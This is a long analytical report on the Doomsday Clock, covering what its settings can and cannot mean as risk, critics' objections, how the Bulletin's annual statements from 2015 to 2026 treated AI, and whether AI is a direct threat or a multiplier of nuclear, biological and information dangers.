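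### Why the seconds are not a probability

Some of the Clock's moves look very different once they are expressed as a share of the time that remained.

| Year | Move | Change in the time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10 minutes to 17 minutes | +70% |
| 2007 | 7 minutes to 5 minutes | −29% |
| 2020 | 120 seconds to 100 seconds | −17% |
| 2023 | 100 seconds to 90 seconds | −10% |
| 2025 | 90 seconds to 89 seconds | −1.1% |
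| 2026 | 89 seconds to 85 seconds | −4.5% |

The Bulletin has no rule for converting the Clock's time into a level of risk, so the Clock's movements do not mean that the world became 4.5 per cent more dangerous during 2025, or that danger fell by 70 per cent in 1991. Two rules that both fit the picture of a clock give very different results. If risk is inversely proportional to the time remaining, the risk in 2026 is 12 times what it was in 1991 (1,020 seconds divided by 85) and nearly five times what it was during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Clock stood at seven minutes. If the dial instead represents a whole day, and the fraction of the day already gone is the chance of catastrophe, that chance has hardly changed, from 98.8 per cent in 1991, the safest year by the Clock, to 99.9 per cent today.

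A probability also needs a defined event and a period of time. Holz has a reasonably clear event in mind, the end of civilisation, in which some people may survive but without electricity, phones or functioning governments. The Clock has no period attached to it. When Shapira asked him for his probability of doom, Holz said he could answer "eighty-five seconds" but that it wouldn't help, and instead gave a broad personal range over roughly a century.

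The Board does not treat the size of a move as a measurement either. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), it explained that the world was already so near the precipice that people should take even a one-second move as "an indication of extreme danger". A year earlier, it had left the Clock at 90 seconds and warned that this did not mean things were getting easier. The Board therefore conveyed nearly the same message by moving the Clock one second as by not moving it. Peace campaigners writing for Common Dreams understandably read the second as a quantity, and could not understand how the Board had arrived at it after two years of escalation in Ukraine.

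Recent moves are small partly because little room is left. The Clock stood at 1,020 seconds to midnight in 1991, and the Board has since used 935 of them. At four seconds a year, the hand would reach midnight in 2048. To avoid that, a Board that finds every year worse than the last has to keep making smaller moves. The ten-second move in 2023 may have expressed more alarm than the two-minute move in 2007, less, or the same amount.

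Comparisons across decades are also weak because, if each decision starts from the Clock's previous setting, today's setting still includes every misjudgement since Langsdorf's first cover. Most of the people who made the later adjustments also never served on the same board. Holz nevertheless told Shapira that humanity is closer than ever to ending itself. He says the Board also considers where the world stands over the history of the Clock, which would be the right way to support that claim. But the white papers he describes are about the past year, and the claim requires comparing 2026 directly with, say, 1962.

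### Holz's equation and AI's share

Holz told Shapira that he has been working on a "doomsday equation", which he hopes will eventually help set the Clock. It would have a separate term for each danger, with a starting estimate, and further terms for how the dangers affect one another. Shapira suggested that the Bulletin publish a table translating the Clock's time into a probability, and Holz liked the idea.

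A minimal version for nuclear weapons (N), climate change (C) and AI (A), which is an illustration and not Holz's own formula, would be:

$$R = r_N + r_C + r_A + c_{NC} + c_{NA} + c_{CA}$$

Here $R$ is the total risk over some fixed period, each $r$ is the risk from one danger by itself, and each $c$ is the extra risk that arises because two dangers exist together. Holz has found that the $c$ terms matter most. Estimating each danger separately gives reasonable-sounding numbers, but even a mild coupling between dangers changes the total radically.

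No such equation would be objective, because civilisation has not ended before and its frequency cannot be calculated from past cases. As Holz concedes, the result will depend heavily on the starting estimates, but people could at least see those estimates. A critic who thought the Board had exaggerated $r_C$ could dispute only that term, and anyone could compare two years to see which term had changed.

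The equation also gives a meaning to the question of how much of the danger is due to AI. Holz illustrates the difficulty by asking whether nuclear weapons or AI would have ended civilisation if an AI system in nuclear command and control malfunctioned and started a war. That case falls under $c_{NA}$, which belongs to both. For climate change, he prefers to compare a world that has it with one that does not, and the same comparison works for AI. Without AI, the total would fall by $r_A + c_{NA} + c_{CA}$, and without nuclear weapons it would fall by $r_N + c_{NC} + c_{NA}$, which counts $c_{NA}$ again. Each danger then has a definite share, but the shares add up to more than the whole. For example, it could be true both that AI is involved in half of all the risk and that nuclear weapons are involved in three-quarters of it.

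Under the present procedure, nobody can say even that much. *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the AI section of the 2026 statement, lists dangers without weighting them. Holz says that AI increasingly dominates the disruptive technologies category, but not how much that category counts relative to the others. Jerry Brown, the Board's executive chair, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reducing the nuclear threat came first for him, with climate change as "another huge threat". Other members may rank the threats the same way, but nobody can tell from the single number they agree on by consensus.

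A single total can also hide opposite changes. If AI became much more dangerous in a year when Russia and the United States signed a new arms treaty, the hand might not move. Something similar happened in 2010, when the Board moved the hand back a minute because of arms talks and the Copenhagen climate summit, while noting that the dangers of climate change were still great.

The Board doesn't say how much each threat contributes to the Clock's time, but journalists tend to fill this in. Country & Town House's *85 Seconds To Midnight* names nuclear warfare, climate change and AI as the main factors influencing the Clock, as if they were of similar size. AI may well have become more dangerous during 2025, and the Board gives reasons for thinking so, but the four-second move is not evidence for it, because the nuclear dangers in the same statement could have produced that move without AI.

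### Pinker's two dates

Steven Pinker calls the Clock a political stunt and argues that it is inconsistent because it was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, than in the "far calmer 2007". He is right about the settings, which were seven minutes to midnight in 1962 and five in 2007. The Bulletin defends the settings with Rabinowitch's rule that the Clock should ignore passing crises.

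This defence would be stronger if the Board still followed the rule. It moved the Clock in 2023 largely because of one war. Two of the three conflicts it cited in 2026, in South Asia and Iran, had stopped months before the announcement. The Board can reply that these conflicts were symptoms of a lasting breakdown in relations between states, but one could have said the same of Cuba in 1962.

The Bulletin could also argue that the two settings do not measure the same thing, since climate change counted in 2007 and did not in 1962. That argument rules out Pinker's comparison, but it also rules out the claim of "closest ever", because the 2026 setting is then no more comparable with the Cold War ones than the 2007 setting was. Holz's own account makes the record hard to believe. He told Shapira that people involved in the close calls of the Cold War compared the outcome to a coin toss, and that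 Kennedy was famous for saying so about Cuba. If the odds in October 1962 were anywhere near that bad, 2026 would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to be worse. Pinker's objection defeats the claim that the Clock can rank one era against another, though the Clock may still be useful as a sign of which way things are going.

### The missing method

Alex Barasch complained in *Slate* that the Bulletin doesn't explain its method or try to quantify it, and that keeping humanity on "permanent, blanket high-alert" doesn't help policy or science. James Ball made the same complaint about method in the *New Statesman* and compared the Bulletin to a doomsday cult without the religion.

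The Bulletin replies that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool". It compares itself to a doctor, who looks at laboratory tests and X-rays before making a diagnosis. The comparison fairly describes how the members work, since experts in many fields combine measurements with judgement. But a doctor knows what happened to other patients with the same symptoms. The Board has only one world to assess, and that world has not been destroyed, so the Board cannot learn from experience whether its assessments are too gloomy.

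The Clock is hard to separate from forecasting. The University of Chicago described it in January 2026 as representing how much time humanity has left to avert catastrophe, which is a natural way to read a countdown. A judgement that danger has increased is also a judgement about the future, even if all the evidence for it is in the past. By disclaiming any forecast, the Bulletin protects itself from being proved wrong, since neither another fifty years without a catastrophe nor a nuclear war next week would refute a setting of 85 seconds to midnight.

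Holz defends the Clock differently, saying that it exists "to start a global conversation" about the threats. That purpose doesn't require a formula. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* places the Clock somewhere between an art project and a precise measurement, which is good enough for prompting discussion. But if the time is only there to get people talking, nobody should cite a record such as "the closest it has ever been" as a finding by scientists.

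The objection about method is therefore sound, and Holz more or less concedes it by wanting an equation. Barasch's claim that the Bulletin explains nothing is weaker, since Holz has described the procedure openly and the statements give reasons at length. But the statements omit the step from those reasons to a number, and any sign of where the members disagreed. Ball's comparison with a cult is unfair, because the Bulletin names no date for the end and has moved the hand away from midnight eight times when it thought governments had earned it.

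However, seven of those eight moves had happened by the end of 1991, and all eight moves since 2010 have been towards midnight. This supports Barasch's point about permanent alert, although it doesn't prove that the Board was wrong each time. Arms treaties lapsed in those years, and carbon dioxide kept rising. But a constant warning gives people little help in judging when to worry more. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026), a reporter who had followed the announcements for a decade admitted to feeling "numb and cynical" about them.

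### A grab bag of threats

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute objected in 2016 that the Clock mixes a "grab bag of threats", and that this can paralyse people. Whether or not it does, the mixing is a problem because someone trying to reduce one of the dangers cannot tell from the Clock whether their efforts made a difference.

Holz answers that the dangers are connected, so separating them is artificial. Climate change, for instance, can help cause a nuclear war. That is a good reason for one Board to study all the dangers together, but not for publishing only the total. A doctor who believes a patient's heart and kidneys affect each other still reports on each separately.

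The Board's statements do treat the threats separately. The 2026 statement has separate sections on nuclear weapons, climate, biology and disruptive technologies, and it ends with specific steps, such as talks on AI in nuclear command and control. In 2025 the Board listed measures against disease that would move the hand back, but it did not say how far any of them would move it. Sandberg's criticism therefore applies almost entirely to the number, but the number is what most people hear about.

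### The charge of political bias

Pinker's word "stunt" overlaps with conservative writers' long-standing accusation that the Bulletin uses the Clock to promote a political agenda. The Bulletin describes the Board as a source of "objective external perspectives", but critics could point to the biographies in the 2026 statement. Five of the 16 people who set the time worked in the Obama or Biden administrations, and Brown was a Democratic governor. No biography mentions a political appointment under a Republican president. The statement's references to "President Trump's war on renewable energy" and "meat-ax budget cuts" in research also weaken the Bulletin's claim to objectivity.

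The Clock's history doesn't suggest a simple preference for one party, though. Six of the eight moves away from midnight came while a Republican was president, including the largest, in 1991 under George H. W. Bush. The Bulletin credited the leadership of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev for the missile treaty that prompted the 1988 move. In 2025 the Board criticised the outgoing Biden administration for showing "little willingness or capacity" to reduce nuclear dangers.

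Keith Payne made a more precise criticism in the *National Review* in 2010, arguing that the Clock gives too much weight to nuclear testing and formal arms control. This criticism holds up, because the Bulletin has moved the hand back for treaties signed by presidents of both parties and forward when talks failed. In 2026 it also counted a planned American missile shield as a danger because it expected Russia and China to respond with more weapons. Someone who thinks that strong defences and a large arsenal prevent war would have moved the hand differently given the same facts. The Board may be right about treaties, but the time it sets reflects its view of them.

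The 2026 statement takes a similar position on AI, treating Trump's revocation of an executive order on AI safety as a dangerous choice of innovation over safety. Someone who thought the order had done little to make AI safer would not have moved the Clock because of its revocation.

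## What the annual statements have said about AI

The Board's statement had only one sentence on AI in 2015, and in 2016 it mentioned AI in a sentence that also covered biotechnology and cyber attacks. In 2024 and 2025 the Board praised the executive order on AI as one of the first useful steps any government had taken on the subject, and in 2026 it criticised the order's revocation.

Most of the annual statements open by announcing the time and the reasons for it, discuss the threats one by one in later sections, and include a list of recommended actions for leaders. A danger described in the opening text may well have influenced the time, while one that comes up only in a later section may be something the Board is just watching.

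### The first mentions

For some years after its 2007 decision, the Board mainly cited nuclear weapons and the climate to explain the Clock's setting. When it moved the hand to five minutes to midnight in January 2012, it cited slow progress on nuclear arms and inaction on the climate, the University of Chicago reported. A year later it considered nuclear arsenals, the slow recovery from the Fukushima reactor accident and extreme weather, among other things, according to Live Science's *End Near?* (2013).

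The next warning came in 2014, when *Top scientists ask UN leaders to act on nuclear weapons, climate change* (Mecklin, 2014), the press release for that January's setting, listed "cyber weapons and killer robots" among the emerging dangers. A killer robot is a weapon that picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. It needs some form of AI, though the press release does not use the term.

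The Board had mentioned AI by January 2015. Its statement that year, *Three Minutes and Counting* (Eden, Rosner and colleagues, 2015), said that advances in AI had led "a number of prominent individuals" to worry about human command and control over the coming decades. The Board did not say whether it shared this concern. It is unclear whether the concern was about officers losing control of their weapons or people losing control of intelligent machines. The same section discusses the Ebola outbreak in West Africa at greater length. AI played no visible part in that year's two-minute move of the Doomsday Clock, which *Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Moves 'Doomsday Clock' Ahead Two Ticks* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2015) attributed to unchecked climate change and the modernisation of nuclear arsenals.

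Nine of the twelve statements from 2015 to 2026 are enough to trace what followed.

| Year | Time to midnight | Where AI appears | Danger named | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Late section | Weaker human command and control | Institutions to deal with misuse of new technologies |
| 2016 | 3 minutes | Late section | Robotic weapons | As in 2015 |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Director's foreword; the Board writes of "autonomous machine systems" | Weapons that decide to kill without a human | As in 2015, plus regulation of autonomous machines |
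| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nowhere by name; a late section covers autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | As in 2015, with autonomous weapons named |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | Late section | Autonomous weapons; wider military, economic and social effects | An international "cooperative system"; nothing in the list |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Late section | Autonomous weapons; AI in military command | Human control of nuclear command; nothing in the list |
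| 2024 | 90 seconds | Heading and text of the technology section | Disinformation, autonomous weapons, surveillance | Agreement on where rules should apply, then on the rules |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Opening text and technology section | Military targeting, design of biological weapons, disinformation | As in 2024 |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Opening text, technology section and list of requests | Design of pathogens, nuclear command, disinformation | Talks on military AI; measures against AI-aided biological threats |

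### Autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2018

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the Board gave its own view of AI for the first time since naming it. It wrote that advances in AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", could create risk on a global scale, as could advances in biotechnology and cyber operations. It reserved the word "existential" for nuclear weapons and climate change, by which it meant that they threatened the existence of civilisation.

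The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) uses the term "artificial intelligence" only in its foreword, where Rachel Bronson wrote that future innovation in AI, biology and the cyber realm might pose challenges similar to those of nuclear power and global warming. The Board itself wrote about autonomous machines, in which it included both self-driving cars and weapons that make "kill" decisions. It warned that without good regulation, the risks could become existential in the coming decades, meaning dangerous "to the whole of humanity or to modern civilization as we know it". This claim was much larger and less careful than the Board's claim in 2016, and the Board did not explain how a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon might threaten civilisation.

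The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) does not contain the term AI. The Board wrote that autonomous weapons, hacking and the misuse of synthetic biology "already pose potential global security risks". It also asked for new institutions to concentrate on two dangers, one of which was autonomous weapons.

In all three years the Board treated AI mainly as a part of weapons, which is understandable because so many of its members specialized in arms control and security. But this left out most of what people were then using AI for.

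### Information warfare, 2019 and 2020

The opening texts of the 2017 and 2018 statements mentioned deception campaigns aimed at elections, but the Board gave the subject much more weight in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019). It argued that "information warfare" was making both nuclear danger and climate change worse. By this it meant lies and manipulation that governments and political groups could spread cheaply across borders and tailor to narrow audiences. It reasoned that a society that cannot agree on facts will struggle to deal with either threat.

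AI had no part in this argument, but it got a paragraph near the end of the technology section, after one on human genome editing in China. The Board called AI's progress "rapid and largely unmanaged" and repeated its worry about autonomous weapons, but added that AI would have growing economic and social effects as well as military ones.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) warned that deepfakes, fabricated recordings that people can hardly tell from real ones, might cause misunderstandings that led to war. The Board did not mention in that passage that AI produces them. In a separate paragraph on AI, it wrote that armed forces were now using AI in command and control, and that research and experience had shown such systems to be vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. It concluded that nuclear command and control must stay "firmly in the hands of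 human decision makers".

By 2020 the Board had made two arguments that it has used in its warnings about AI since 2024. The first is that bad information weakens a society's response to every other danger. The second is that unreliable machines should not help to decide on nuclear war.

### Generative AI, 2024

Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, reached the general public with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. The more capable GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. The statement's section on such technologies was now headed "AI and other disruptive technologies to watch".

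The Board reported that some respected experts feared existential risks from further rapid progress in AI, while others thought those risks speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. It called the issue "highly contested". It also argued that AI can do physical harm only when linked to something that acts on the physical world, and gave the example of ChatGPT connected to a nuclear launch button.

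The Board had no such doubts about disinformation. It wrote that it was "abundantly clear" that AI could vastly accelerate the corruption of information, which might keep the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Board had made this argument in 2019 and now added AI to it. It also described how authoritarian governments used AI to watch, censor and manipulate their citizens, and mentioned American plans to field thousands of autonomous weapons within two years.

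The section is more hopeful than most of the Board's writing on nuclear weapons. The Board wrote that, "fortunately", many countries were beginning to regulate AI. Besides President Biden's executive order, it cited the European Union's proposed rules and two international declarations. Twenty-eight countries supported the declaration agreed at Bletchley Park in England, and 51 supported the one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

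### Targeting, pathogens and nuclear command, 2025 and 2026

In the opening text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' January 2025 statement, the Board wrote that armed forces had used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, that terrorists or states might use it to design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist, and that it made false information easier to spread and harder to detect. In a later section, the Board added that Israel had reportedly used an AI-based system to draw up lists of targets in Gaza, that the American military was asking contractors to build AI into non-nuclear command and control, and that Russia had publicly said it planned to use AI in its nuclear command and control.

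AI was already being used for targeting, whereas most of the Board's earlier warnings about AI had concerned future dangers. Its warning about biological design was closer to a forecast. Governments and scientists were best placed to reduce that risk, but the Board observed that they hesitated to restrict AI in biology because they feared missing important discoveries.

A year later the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began its opening text with a list of dangers that included "the potential threat of artificial intelligence, and other apocalyptic dangers". The Board then described an AI-designed pathogen that people would have no effective defence against. The technology section attributed the same worry only to "some researchers". The biology section gave better grounds for it than either passage, because it described AI models that could already design working viruses.

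The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might become part of the systems that support the decision. The Bulletin's Board was concerned that officers could come to depend too heavily on systems whose workings they cannot inspect. Requiring a human decision does not remove that danger, because the human may base that decision on the system's output.

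As an example of disinformation, the Board wrote that President Donald Trump had personally distributed AI-generated videos about the "medbed", a supposed medical device from a conspiracy theory. It also worried about the inaccuracy of language models, which organisations were now using in critical processes. The American order on AI safety no longer applied, and the European Union's AI Act had come into force but was under pressure from the American government and industry lobbyists.

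Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight days before the Board published a statement that still listed it among the encouraging first steps.

The Board also reused other passages with little change. In both 2025 and 2026, it wrote in nearly identical sentences that the head of Strategic Command had "recently" made his remark about AI. In both 2024 and 2025, it wrote that the United States would deploy thousands of autonomous weapons "in the next two years". A repeated warning may reflect a continuing danger, but it is weak evidence that the members reconsidered the question.

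In 2025 the Board wrote that deepfakes "could" have consequential effects on public information, and in 2026 that they "will" unless somebody introduces controls. The 2025 statement also called the idea of AI as an existential threat on its own "highly speculative", though it expected the dangers to grow with each generation of models. The 2026 section on AI omits that passage. It also omits any explicit warning about lethal autonomous weapons, the AI danger the Board had raised most often since 2014, and mentions "autonomous systems" only in a list of military uses. The Board did not explain either omission. Its members may have changed their minds about existential risk, or the editor may only have needed the space.

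### What moved the Clock

The Board has moved the Clock six times since 2016 and has never given AI as the main reason.

In 2016 the Board left the hand at three minutes to midnight because worsening relations between nuclear powers had cancelled out two diplomatic successes, the nuclear agreement with Iran and the Paris climate accord. In 2017 it moved the hand forward 30 seconds, citing the lack of progress on nuclear weapons and climate change, Trump's remarks on both subjects, and Russian interference in the American election through hacking and false news. The Board had never before moved the hand by less than a minute, and explained that it did so because Trump had been president for only a few days. It did not connect the hacking or false news with AI.

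The 2018 move was mainly about nuclear weapons. The Bulletin wrote that "the greatest risks last year arose in the nuclear realm" and pointed above all to North Korea's progress towards a missile that could carry a thermonuclear warhead to the American mainland. Bronson wrote in the foreword that the nuclear situation took "center stage". The Board's other major reason was that the United States had backed away from its leading role in the world.

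The Board left the hand in place in 2019 and moved it 20 seconds closer to midnight in 2020. It took unusual care to explain why the danger was now greater than in the Cold War, when there were tens of thousands more warheads. It wrote that the nuclear and climate threats had not eased, that leaders were now also dismantling the treaties and institutions that had kept those threats in check, and that information warfare made all this worse. AI was a minor part of the statement, mentioned as one of several technologies that made warfare faster and more automated.

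The Board moved the Clock by ten seconds in 2023 largely because of the war in Ukraine. It left the Clock unchanged in January 2024, the first setting since the release of GPT-4. If the Board had thought that generative AI greatly increased the danger to civilisation, this was the obvious time to show it. The members may have felt that the new regulations and declarations offset the new risk, but it seems more likely that they were unwilling to move the Clock for a danger they had just called contested.

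The one-second move of 2025 is harder to attribute to a single event. The Board wrote that there had been "no calamitous new developments" in nuclear weapons during 2024. It blamed leaders for failing to change course on well-known dangers, and the opening text now included AI among the dangers.

AI came closest to being a cause of the Clock's movement in 2026, when the Board blamed a failure of leadership. The Board's evidence included the revoked order and the rush by the United States, Russia and China to bring AI into their armed forces, but it also cited the nuclear and climate dangers in the statement.

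### What the Board asked for

The requests about nuclear weapons have been far more specific than those about AI, judging by whether anyone could tell a year later if leaders had carried them out.

The difference is greatest in 2018. The Board wanted the American and North Korean armed forces to open a communication channel. It wanted the United States and China to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the United States to keep to the agreement with Iran unless there was credible evidence that Iran was cheating. It also asked the United States and Russia not to build new low-yield nuclear weapons. On autonomous weapons, it asked "the countries of the world" to collaborate on creating institutions to deal with misuse, but did not suggest what powers these institutions should have or who should set them up. It had made much the same request in each of the three previous years.

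That request disappeared from the list in 2019. In its paragraph on AI, the Bulletin instead called for a cooperative system that would increase the benefits of machine intelligence and reduce its "potential downsides". Nobody could tell whether governments had done this. That year's nuclear list, by contrast, included extending New START beyond 2021, a step with a deadline and a text that both sides had already signed.

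The Board made its clearest demand on AI in 2020, when it wrote that humans must keep control of nuclear command. But it left this demand out of its list of requests, even though it could easily have added AI to the talks it proposed there between the United States and Russia on cyber warfare, missile defences, weapons in space and hypersonic missiles.

In 2024 and 2025 the Board described two challenges for any regulation. Governments would first have to agree on where common rules should apply, such as in the military or biotechnology, and then on what the rules should be and how to implement them. This order is sensible, but the Board did not say what the rules should be.

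The 2026 requests are an improvement because two of the four concern AI, and one names the countries that should act. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss "meaningful guidelines" for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. It also asked for international cooperation on "meaningful measures" to reduce the risk of anyone using AI to create biological threats. It did not specify what the guidelines or measures should be.

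By then the nuclear requests had become less specific too. The Board asked the United States and Russia to "resume dialogue about limiting their nuclear arsenals" but named no treaty, as the last one was about to expire. It also asked all nuclear powers to keep observing the moratorium on explosive tests, and compliance with that request was still easy to check. The nuclear requests remain more specific than the AI ones, but the gap has narrowed, partly because the nuclear requests have lost much of their earlier detail.

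The Board's requests about AI are understandably vague, since requests about nuclear weapons can refer to decades of treaties with agreed definitions and limits, and governments have little of the kind for AI. But the Board could have been more specific without a treaty. It could have included its own 2020 rule in its list of requests. In 2026 it asked Congress to repudiate Trump's policy on renewable energy, but it did not ask anyone to restore the order on AI safety, even though the same statement described the loss of that order as dangerous.

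The Board is due to set the Clock again in January 2027. In September 2026, Holz described AI as an extremely urgent threat. This suggests that AI will again be prominent in the statement, but it doesn't indicate what time the Board will choose.

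## Whether AI is a threat in itself or makes other threats worse

The Board made its clearest argument about what kind of danger AI is in January 2024. The argument assumes that AI can do physical harm only through linked devices. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that connecting the nuclear launch button to ChatGPT would certainly put humanity's existence at risk, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI".

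The Board also had a real example from work published the month before, in which researchers had coupled language models to a laboratory run by robots to make new materials. The Board concluded that "bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems" could threaten humanity's existence. On this account AI is a threat multiplier, because people decide which systems to connect it to and those systems cause the deaths.

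Software can itself be a source of danger, even though it clearly needs something to act through. A launch button wired to a chatbot is far more dangerous than one that only a president can press, although the warheads are the same.

Rachel Bronson, who then led the Bulletin, was more tentative the following month. In a recording that Shapira played to Holz in 2026, she recalls that many people in the AI industry were calling their own technology existential, and that the Bulletin found this familiar and thought it should listen. But she says "we're not yet convinced that it's existential", then rephrases this to say that the Board was not yet convinced AI was more than a tool that individuals still controlled. Her rephrasing suggests that evidence of people losing control would have changed the Board's mind.

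### Nuclear decisions that people still make

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Futurism reported that a senior American official has also said the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons. In the same report, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who sits on the Science and Security Board, said the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether and how to bring AI into nuclear command and control.

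Such promises may address the less likely danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is ever likely to let a machine decide on a launch, but that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war. The mechanisms it gives are arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican warned that an "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

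On 2 October 2026, the Bulletin published a more detailed argument of this kind by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, the cyber policy specialist who had rejoined the Board in June. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that AI need not launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm to start a nuclear war.

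They begin with weaknesses that people have even without computers. Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" for the way feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims, so that a leader can register a million deaths as only a number. Attention is also limited, so an urgent aim, such as saving troops or ending a war, can crowd out thoughts of ruined agriculture and mass starvation, which are harder to picture.

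The evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major Iranian city that would end the war sooner, with no further American troops killed. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others 2 million. Support was 31.6 per cent at 100,000 deaths and 27.6 per cent at 2 million, so a twentyfold increase reduced support by only four percentage points.

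Later the participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike, which looked better next to the larger one.

Slovic and Lin stress that nobody had misled the participants about the casualties. They conclude that more accurate AI would not be enough, because accurate figures do not ensure that a leader gives the suffering behind them its proper weight.

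Slovic and Lin treat AI as a source of pressure. Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them, and some are false or lack context. In a military exercise they imagine, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. It reports only the movement, but an uncertain, worried official takes it as a sign of possible preparations.

The experiment is good evidence about numbing, but it didn't test AI. Its participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, so the results don't show how a president with advisers would act, or whether large numbers of machine-made reports make numbing worse. The result about comparing options may be the most relevant to decision support. If a worse option makes a terrible one look acceptable, software that drafts a longer list of strikes could make a nuclear strike more likely, even with a human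 making the choice. Slovic and Lin raise the same concern about a Pentagon review meant to give the president more nuclear options, though they don't connect the review with AI.

### The Chinese ship

An incident from the spring of 2026 is better evidence about AI, although it was not a nuclear crisis. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the American military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

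Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

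This chatbot affected the physical world through people who read a document and believed it, although nobody had connected the chatbot to a weapon. The Board's premise about linked devices leaves out this route, but the Board's worry about disinformation, in the same 2024 statement, depends on it.

One of CNN's anonymous sources said that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, goes further and writes that it could have led to human extinction. That seems too strong. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions before anyone used a nuclear weapon. People also caught the error, though late. Biddle is more convincing in pointing out that all this happened under direct human supervision. A rule that humans must make the final decision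 would have changed nothing, since humans already made every decision.

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning systems could help to prevent escalation, provided that people understand the risks better than they do now. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, mentions more efficient maintenance and operational planning as benefits, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not involve machine learning, and a system that recognised such errors quickly would be useful. Nobody yet knows whether the benefits outweigh the new kinds of error that AI could introduce.

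### Pathogens and public information

The biological route has more steps, and fewer of them need AI. A model trained on genomes proposes a genetic sequence. Someone then has to obtain the DNA, make a working virus from it, grow the virus, test whether it behaves as the model predicted, and release it. The Board wrote in 2026 that models can already design working viruses, but that is only the first step, and the others require a laboratory, materials and skill.

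Automation may make the later steps easier too. The robot laboratory that the Board cited in 2024 is an early example from chemistry. Its builders wanted new materials and were not being reckless. There would be equally good reasons to build a similar laboratory for biology, so it is hard to say in advance which human decision to connect AI to equipment is the bad one.

The launch-button reasoning fits AI-designed pathogens badly. Warheads exist whether or not anyone connects AI to them, so one can at least say that the warheads are the threat. A pathogen that no biologist could have designed unaided would not exist without AI. Although the virus would be what kills people, treating it as the only threat would be a poor guide to prevention, since restricting the design tools might be one of the better ways to stop it.

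Corrupted information, the third route, kills almost nobody directly, but the Board fears it will keep societies from dealing with the other dangers. For this to happen, AI has to make convincing falsehoods easier to produce, enough people have to believe them or stop believing anything, and governments have to act differently as a result.

Holz told Shapira that disinformation, partly fuelled by AI, is a huge risk "we're seeing right now". The falsehoods are plainly already here, but it is hard to show how much policy would differ without them. The public relations campaign against climate science succeeded long before chatbots were in common use, and governments neglected arms control for their own reasons. Even a small effect on policy would matter, though, because a weaker response makes every danger on the Clock worse.

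### How much of the risk to attribute to AI

An invented example shows how far the answer depends on the rule for attributing risk. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year without AI and 1.5 per cent with it, and that it stays the same from year to year. If $p$ is the yearly chance, the chance of at least one war in 25 years is

$$1-(1-p)^{25}$$

This comes to about 22 per cent without AI and about 31 per cent with it. The yearly figures are made up, not estimated.

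In 2024 the Board asked which weapon does the killing. By that rule the whole 31 per cent is nuclear, and AI accounts for none of the rise. Under the with-and-without comparison that Holz prefers for climate change, AI accounts for the entire rise of about nine percentage points, even though the wars are the same.

AI could also lower the risk. If it improved early warning enough to reduce the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, the 25-year risk would fall from 22 to 18 per cent. Anyone counting risks by weapon would miss both this benefit and the harm.

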